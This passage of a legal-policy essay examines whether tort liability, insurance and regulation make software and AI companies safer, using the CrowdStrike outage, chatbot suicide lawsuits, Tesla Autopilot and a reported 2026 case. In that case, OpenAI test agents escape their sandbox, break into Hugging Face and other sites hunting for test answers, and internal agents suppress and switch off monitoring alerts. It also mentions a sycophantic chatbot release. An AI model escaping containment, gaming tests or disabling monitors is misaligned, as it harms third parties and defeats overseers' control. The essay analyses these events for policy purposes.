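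Some of the airlines' losses fell on their insurers. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that seven insurers had paid United and that United was suing the eighth, Homesite, for $5 million. Homesite argues that other parties have already compensated United in full (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). An insurer that pays a customer can normally take over the customer's claim against the vendor, but the vendor's liability cap would apply to the insurer too.

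CrowdStrike's own expenses from the outage reached about $196 million, after insurance, by the end of April 2026, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report, and a later quarterly filing. That total, which includes research, marketing and administrative costs, is less than 4% of the estimated loss to Fortune 500 companies. CrowdStrike calls its settlement offers to customers "immaterial" and expects insurance to cover all of them. It also gave customers extra products and subscription time to keep them from leaving.

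The missing test would probably have been worth running even without strict liability. Suppose CrowdStrike had expected to pay only 2% of a $5.4 billion loss, or $108 million, and had put the chance of such an outage at one in a thousand. The expected cost would still have been $108,000, far more than the cost of running the file on a spare Windows computer. Skipping the test therefore looks like an oversight rather than a deliberate attempt to save money. Larger damages might have made managers search harder for such gaps, but companies can overlook inexpensive tests under any liability rule.

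Releasing files in stages delays protection against new attacks for some customers, so a company has to weigh that delay against the danger of a faulty file. If it bears only a small part of the damage a faulty file causes, it may release too fast. A court would also find the fault in CrowdStrike's program easier to judge than most bugs, because the company's own definition of the feature specified 21 items and the program didn't match it.

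### Chatbots and young users

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She claimed that the app was defectively designed and that the defendants failed to warn of its dangers. In December two Texas families sued Character.AI over harm to their children.

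Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. On 21 May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. She held that the app was a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let claims against Google proceed, including a claim that Google had supplied a component of the product.

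That ruling made strict liability for chatbots a realistic prospect in America, but as a trial court's decision it does not bind other judges. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued in August, alleging that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to release the model before a Google product. Seven more lawsuits over suicides and delusions followed in November.

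Both companies changed their products repeatedly during this period:

| Date | Legal and political events | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces a suicide helpline notice, stricter filtering for minors and a reminder after an hour of use |
| December 2024 | Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
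| March 2025 | | Character.AI introduces activity reports for parents |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven chatbot companies | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning them for minors | OpenAI retrains ChatGPT on sensitive conversations, and Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
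| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | OpenAI starts to estimate users' ages from their behaviour |
| February 2026 | | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

Some of these announcements came within days of a lawsuit. Companies cannot design and build a new safeguard that quickly, so they had probably begun the work earlier, but the lawsuits may have affected when they finished or announced it. OpenAI's changes in October 2025 did include testing. The company said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

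Publicity alone can also make companies change quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users mocked it online, and OpenAI withdrew it within days, before any of these families had sued the company. OpenAI admitted it had not tested specifically for flattery before the release, although some testers had felt that the model's behavior seemed slightly off. It promised to treat such problems as a reason to stop a launch.

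Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors is harder to explain by customer pressure. Many of its young users were upset, and the company gave up part of its market, though it said that under-18s were less than 10% of its users. The decision came one day after the senators' bill appeared, and the company attributed it to news reports and questions from regulators. It did not mention the lawsuits, but a company being sued has good reason not to suggest that the claimants were right.

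The chatbot cases are therefore the third-best evidence, behind the two payments examples. Liability, publicity and the threat of regulation together produced real changes in less than two years, but it is unclear how much each contributed. The cases also involved the deaths of children, which attract far more attention than a wrong answer about a drug dose or a tax return.

### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

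In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Their lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them watching the road, and exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's automatic speed control. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. It set compensation at $129 million and assigned Tesla a third of the blame, making the company responsible for about $43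 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial. Within weeks of the verdict, it settled two other lawsuits over fatal crashes in California. So the verdict changed how Tesla handled lawsuits, but its effect on the cars is much less clear.

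Tesla made its most relevant safety change before the trial. In December 2023, after a long federal investigation, it recalled more than two million cars for a software update that gave inattentive drivers more warnings. In early 2026 it stopped including Autopilot with new cars in the United States and dropped the name from its Californian marketing. By then California's motor vehicle regulator was threatening to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars because of the name. Tesla also had a commercial motive, since it wanted customers to subscribe to its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving.

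Tesla even relaxed one precaution. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the latest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although texting while driving is illegal in most states. This suggests that a $243 million verdict over a distracted driver did not make Tesla much more cautious. Tesla may have expected to win on appeal, and the award was small for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The case ranks fourth, just ahead of CrowdStrike's, because the verdict has a clear date but regulators seem to have prompted most of the changes around that time.

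### Restricted features and stricter terms

A company can reduce its liability without improving its product, for example by switching off the part that causes complaints. In 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it had to write certain people's names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as a criminal. Blocking his name prevented that falsehood but didn't make ChatGPT less likely to invent crimes about other people. It also kept ChatGPT from giving accurate answers about him.

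Restricting access is sometimes the right response, such as when a company can't make a companion chatbot safe for 13-year-olds and keeps them off it. Shavell's argument about activity levels supports this. But the company may also withdraw useful features that it could have tested and repaired. If a pharmacy chatbot refused to answer any question about doses, it would never give a dangerous dose, but some customers would guess how much to take.

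Changing the terms of use costs even less. In October 2025 OpenAI published a revised policy telling customers not to use its services for tailored medical or legal advice without involving a licensed professional. After reports that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical or legal questions, OpenAI said the chatbot's behaviour had not changed. A few months later it launched a version of ChatGPT for health questions. The policy might help OpenAI in court, but a patient who asked about a drug would get the same answer as before.

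OpenAI used its terms in this way against the Raines. Responding to their lawsuit in November 2025, it pointed out that its terms forbade minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and users to bypass its safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. The second argument deserves weight because it concerns how the product behaved. The first is weaker because OpenAI knew that many teenagers used ChatGPT but did not check their ages. If courts accepted defences based on terms of use, companies would have a reason to write longer terms rather than test more.

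Insurers have also begun to exclude the risk from AI agents, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that most of this risk currently falls under ordinary policies that neither mention it nor charge for it. An AI company without insurance has more of its own money at stake, and so more reason to test, if it could pay a large claim. But it also has no insurer that might inspect its testing before agreeing to cover it, as the Hartford company's engineers inspected boilers.

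### Why lawyers discourage written findings

After a security breach, an American company often hires a law firm, which then hires the technical investigators. This makes it easier to argue that the investigation is covered by legal privilege, which keeps a lawyer's work for a client confidential. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. It found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who at the company could see the findings, and sometimes asked for no written report.

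In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a report that the security firm Mandiant had written about the bank's 2019 data breach. Capital One had shared the report with about fifty employees and several regulators, and the court decided that the bank would have commissioned something similar even without a lawsuit. The ruling gave lawyers a reason to advise other companies to share such reports with fewer people, even if that meant withholding them from the engineers who have to prevent the next breach.

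Liability probably harms software safety most by discouraging companies from writing down what went wrong, because a team that never reads about a failure can't write a test for it. Anderson complained in 1993 that designers of security systems repeated old mistakes because nobody published the failures, whereas air crash investigators told every pilot and manufacturer what they had found. He also warned suppliers that a court could order them to hand over their design notes, source code and test data to hostile experts. He saw that as a reason for better quality control, but it also gives suppliers a reason to write less down.

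The interviews show what lawyers advise but not how many breaches the advice has caused. The effect isn't universal. CrowdStrike published a 12-page account of its mistakes eight days after Delta's first legal letter, and disclosed that its tests had never covered the 21st field. Its customers wanted an explanation before they would trust another update, and silence might have cost it more than the lawsuits. A company faces no such demand if nobody has noticed its failure. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face may make AI companies more reluctant to publish such accounts.

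Missing evidence can also hurt the company. In the Miami case, Tesla said it did not have important crash data, but an expert hired by the claimants recovered the data from the car's computer. The claimants' lawyers used this to argue that Tesla had hidden evidence. The European directive's presumption against companies that withhold evidence creates a similar risk, though a company may still avoid writing a report it has no duty to write.

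Strict liability should give companies less reason than negligence does to avoid putting findings about a failure in writing. In a negligence case, a memo showing that the company knew about the problem in May may decide whether it was careless. Under true strict liability, the company owes the same compensation whether or not it knew, so it may as well learn what it can from the failure. Written findings would still carry some risk, because they can help prove that the product was defective, and American juries can award punitive damages against a company that ignored a known risk. If courts also judged defects by how well the company had searched for them, as Musser expects, most of the advantage over negligence would disappear.

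Lawmakers could reduce the problem with a statute that protects an investigator's recommendations from use in court but still lets claimants obtain the facts and test data. Insurers could also help by encouraging or requiring a structured report on the causes of an AI failure before they settle a major claim, as Trout and colleagues propose. A company that wrote nothing down might then have to pay for the whole loss itself.

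## Can liability reach harm to strangers and harm too large to pay for?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. It meant to confine the AI agents to a sandbox, a test environment isolated from the internet, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and were looking for answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI learned of the break-in days later from Hugging Face.

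As a stranger to the test, Hugging Face had accepted no licence for these models, so no liability cap limits what it could claim. Product liability also does not require the victim to be a customer. American courts let a pedestrian sue the maker of a car whose brakes failed, for example. But the rule in *Greenman* applies to products that a manufacturer has put on the market, and OpenAI was still experimenting with these versions. Hugging Face's losses were also probably mostly financial, such as the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems.

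A negligence claim does not require a product, but it is also hard to win for financial loss alone. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California ruled on a gas leak that had driven thousands of people out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. It held that local businesses could not sue the gas company in negligence for the loss of their customers, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. Hugging Face has a better argument, since the agents entered its own computers, but it might still have to persuade a court that copying data damages property.

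These gaps matter more because the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts say American law may not cover rogue agents.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two laws that do not require a product or a customer. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control over its tests. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as a factory polluting a town's air. Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance through unsafe testing that endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

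In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Other targets included the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and RubyGems, a library of shared code. Some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

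OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not cooperate and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. Pusateri's point about other labs may be fair, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing.

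The fines could be tiny or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. Bonta asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted every misleading message to the public as a violation, which led to penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson in a case over pelvic implants. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

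An order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than the fines. Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance reaches. A California appeals court used it in 2017 to make former sellers of lead paint pay to clean up old houses, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioids. California's case against OpenAI is easier in one respect, because it concerns what OpenAI itself did rather than what customers did with a product. But none of this is likely to compensate Hugging Face. The fines would go to the government, and restitution returns money that a company obtained improperly, but none of Hugging Face's costs went to OpenAI.

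### AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity

Several legal scholars would apply the blasting rule to AI, so that a company pays for the damage it causes however careful it was. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that no safeguard can fully remove, much as blasting always carries some risk of flying debris. Under this rule, judges and juries would not have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required. Deven Desai, a legal scholar at Georgia Tech, raised the same idea in The Conversation. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues for the rule on the grounds that AI's creators admit they do not know what their technology can do.

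Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, applies the argument about activity levels to AI. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he points out that when an SUV hits somebody, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court hearing a negligence claim against OpenAI would probably ask whether the sandbox was secure and whether anybody was watching it. It would be unlikely to ask whether OpenAI should have been training models to attack computers at all. Under the blasting rule, OpenAI would have to consider that question itself, because it would pay for the harm even if it had been careful.

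The rule covers only danger that remains after everyone has taken reasonable care, so the Hugging Face attack is an awkward test case. If Bonta is right that better isolation and monitoring would have prevented the attack, negligence law already covers it. Pusateri's reply that no major lab has solved the problem arguably supports the scholars' case more than OpenAI's, since it suggests that ordinary care cannot remove the danger.

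Courts have also traditionally applied the rule to activities that threaten physical harm. Porcaro concedes this but thinks courts could extend it, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects. An agent that shut down a hospital's equipment would fit the rule much better than one that copied five datasets.

The hardest objection is that the rule excludes activities in common usage, and more than a billion people use AI. Weil and Porcaro could reply that hardly anyone trains frontier models or tests them on cyberattacks. That reply may not be enough by itself, because the American Law Institute's commentary treats supplying electricity as common even though few companies do it, since the wires reach nearly every home. A court might likewise treat a chatbot as common because millions of people use it. But the public does not use an experimental model in a sandbox, so the objection is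 fairly weak for testing and much stronger for products already on sale.

Weil accepts that existing doctrine, applied mechanically, would probably not make AI developers strictly liable. He thinks courts should extend it if they become convinced that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026), he called for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks.

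One argument against extending the rule is that strict liability could stop work that would do more good than harm, as it could with free software. Ramakrishnan considers the benefits that a developer creates for people who never pay it, such as patients cured by an antibiotic that a model helped to find. This concern is serious for useful products, but it hardly justifies excusing a company from isolating its tests.

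Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for the whole loss. A victim could then collect from whichever could pay, but a small pharmacy that used the model might owe the full damages for a fault in somebody else's work. Limiting the rule to training and testing would avoid this, because only the developer trains and tests the model.

### When the harm is larger than the company

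Strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose an AI project has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the developer is worth $10 billion, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A $300 million safety measure that halved the chance of harm would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the developer's expected loss by only $50 million, so the developer would refuse it.

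Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses how liability affects parties that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. In the example, a $300 million safety measure cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to half of 1%. Under strict liability, a company would buy the measure only if it was worth more than $60 billion, because half of 1% of $60 billion is $300 million. As when enforcement is weak, negligence could do better if the court was well informed. A company that bought the measure would owe nothing, and one that did not would risk a 1% chance of losing everything, so any company worth more than $30 billion would buy it. A $40 billion company would therefore take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability, which is an argument against relying on strict liability alone for very large risks.

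The leading AI developers are worth far more than $60 billion, so they would pass this test. But a company worth $500 billion could pay at most 5% of a $10 trillion loss. Weil explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that ordinary damages cannot deter harm too large for anyone to pay for, and that after a bad enough catastrophe there might be no court left to award them.

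A large company can also make itself judgment-proof by moving dangerous work into a subsidiary with little money. A 1998 US Supreme Court decision made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) that toxic emissions from subsidiaries then rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the subsidiaries invested less in reducing pollution. Routine pollution is very different from a rare catastrophe, but the finding suggests that companies respond when the law limits what they can lose. A liability law for AI should therefore let victims claim from the parent company.

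### Punitive damages for near misses

The main remedy in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) is to charge companies for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When a company's AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages to the compensation, based on the risk the company took of causing harm too large for it to pay for. American law normally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil would allow them without either.

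Suppose the $10 billion company's project also has a 10% chance of a near miss that does $50 million of damage. The company would bear only $100 million of the $1 billion expected loss from the catastrophe, leaving $900 million unpaid. Because near misses happen one time in ten, a court would have to award $9 billion in punitive damages for each one to recover that amount. With those damages, if the $300 million measure halved both risks, it would cut the company's expected liability by about $500 million, so the company would buy it.

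The award in this example is 180 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so judges would probably have to cut this one. The award would also nearly bankrupt the company. If near misses were half as likely, the award would have to be $18 billion, which the company could not pay.

A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. In the Hugging Face case, the direct damage seems to have been small, but hundreds of agents had worked together for days without OpenAI noticing. One expert might put the chance of the same failure leading to a catastrophe at one in 1,000, and another at one in 100,000. The award would be a hundred times larger under the first estimate. Weil acknowledges that the calculation is difficult. An award based on a rough estimate may still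 be better than none, since without one the company treats most of the risk as free. But a company that cannot predict the award will find it hard to decide which precautions are worth buying.

The punishment might also lead companies to prevent the wrong accidents. Suppose a $20 million filter would stop every near miss but leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. The company would buy it, because it would save the company about $905 million. With no near misses left to pay for, the company would then refuse the $300 million measure, which would again save it only $50 million. The public would still face almost the whole risk and would lose the warnings that near misses provide. Weil concedes this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the award depend heavily on how closely the small harm is tied to the large risk, so that companies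 gain most from precautions that reduce both. That is right in principle, but courts would have to know which precautions reduce both, and AI researchers often don't know that themselves.

### When insurance makes companies safer

Compulsory insurance would deal with the judgment-proof problem more directly. If the $10 billion company had to insure against the full $100 billion loss, an insurer would charge at least $1 billion. If the insurer could see that the safety measure halved the risk, it could charge $500 million less, and the company would spend $300 million on the measure to get the discount. Weil favours such requirements, with the required cover rising as models gain more dangerous capabilities (Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026)).

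But if the insurer can't judge how well the measure works, the premium stays the same and the company gains nothing by taking it. Insurance would then slightly weaken the company's incentive, since without insurance it stood to save $50 million.

Evidence from other industries fits this reasoning. Until around 1999, a Texas state fund covered the cleanup of leaks from underground petrol tanks and did not charge owners more for riskier tanks. Texas then switched to private insurance, and insurers charged more for old or badly protected tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. By contrast, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that American laws requiring car insurance led to more road deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care. Insurers in those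 years could hardly observe how somebody drove, whereas they can check the age of a tank.

Insurers also learn from claims, as the boiler insurers did. When ransomware claims soared around 2020, many cyber insurers began to insist on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. It was cheap and easy to check, and insurers had seen enough attacks to know that it helped. They were much less successful at working out which of a company's other security practices reduced its losses.

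*Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), by Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, proposes that insurers do the same for AI by setting standards, auditing companies against them and charging less for safer systems. All three run or work with a company that sells such insurance, so they have a financial interest in the idea. The proposal seems sound for frequent, modest harms, such as wrong answers from the pharmacy's chatbot. An insurer covering a thousand pharmacies could compare their claims to find out whether sending dose questions to a pharmacist works. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, so an insurer would have to guess at the risk and would probably prefer not to cover them.

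Many insurers are already refusing much smaller AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion covering almost any use of AI. Under the silent cover that Trout and colleagues described, the pharmacy has no reason to question its developer more closely or drop the chatbot, but an exclusion may lead it to do either.

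Developers can buy some insurance, but not nearly enough for a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is 0.3% of the $100 billion loss in the example. Nicholas Weaver's objection about the Blaster worm applies here too, because a fault in a widely used model could affect all its deployers on the same day. If Congress required $100 billion of cover now, no insurer would sell it, and the requirement would in effect ban the activity. Some supporters might welcome a ban, but legislators should then debate it openly.

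Weil's punitive damages also conflict with insurance law in some states. California does not let companies insure against punitive damages, because insurance would weaken the punishment. But without insurance, the $9 billion award in the example is useful only against a company that can pay $9 billion. Lawmakers who wanted both insurance and punitive damages would have to allow this coverage, which would give insurers a reason to investigate near misses.

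### Government backstops and approval before release

Governments have solved part of this problem for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear site must carry private insurance, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Operators aren't liable beyond that limit, and Congress decides what to do about the rest. The official estimate of the cost of the Fukushima disaster in Japan is roughly ten times the limit.

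The shared payment gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an institute that inspects its members' plants, though fear of losing public support and of stricter regulation was probably a stronger motive than the shared payment. A similar pool could work for AI because only a few companies build the most capable models. If Anthropic and Google had to help pay for harm from an escape from OpenAI's sandbox, they would want to know how OpenAI had built it. But AI developers compete for the same customers, which nuclear operators seldom do, so they would be reluctant to show one another their research.

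A government could also insure AI developers itself. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory state cover for catastrophes that private insurers will not accept, with a fee that rises with the estimated risk. A flat fee, like the vaccine tax, would not reward safer companies. The government would be as uncertain about the risk as a private insurer, and developers might lobby for low fees. However, the government could charge for a risk even if it could never pay for the whole loss, and the charge alone would discourage the riskiest projects.

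Approval before release does not depend on what a company can pay. A regulator could require the $300 million measure, as the FDA required a hardware lock on the Therac-25. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law should mostly fill gaps until such regulation exists. Weil replied that liability should be central because it directly addresses the underlying problem, which is that AI companies impose risks on other people without paying for them. Liability also lets companies use what they know about their own systems, while a regulator has to find out which precautions work. This argument is strong for harms a company can pay for, but van der Merwe and his co-authors have the better case for harms far beyond its means, because the company then has too little reason to use its knowledge. The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from ARI, an advocacy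 group that favours AI regulation, calls for more work on combining approaches to liability, and the figures above suggest that no single approach is enough.

Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened while OpenAI was still testing. A regulator would have to inspect the sandbox before a dangerous test began and have the power to stop the test. It could not rely on the developer's own alarms. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents it was using inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The regulator would therefore need a separate record of what left the test network, kept on equipment the agents could not reach.
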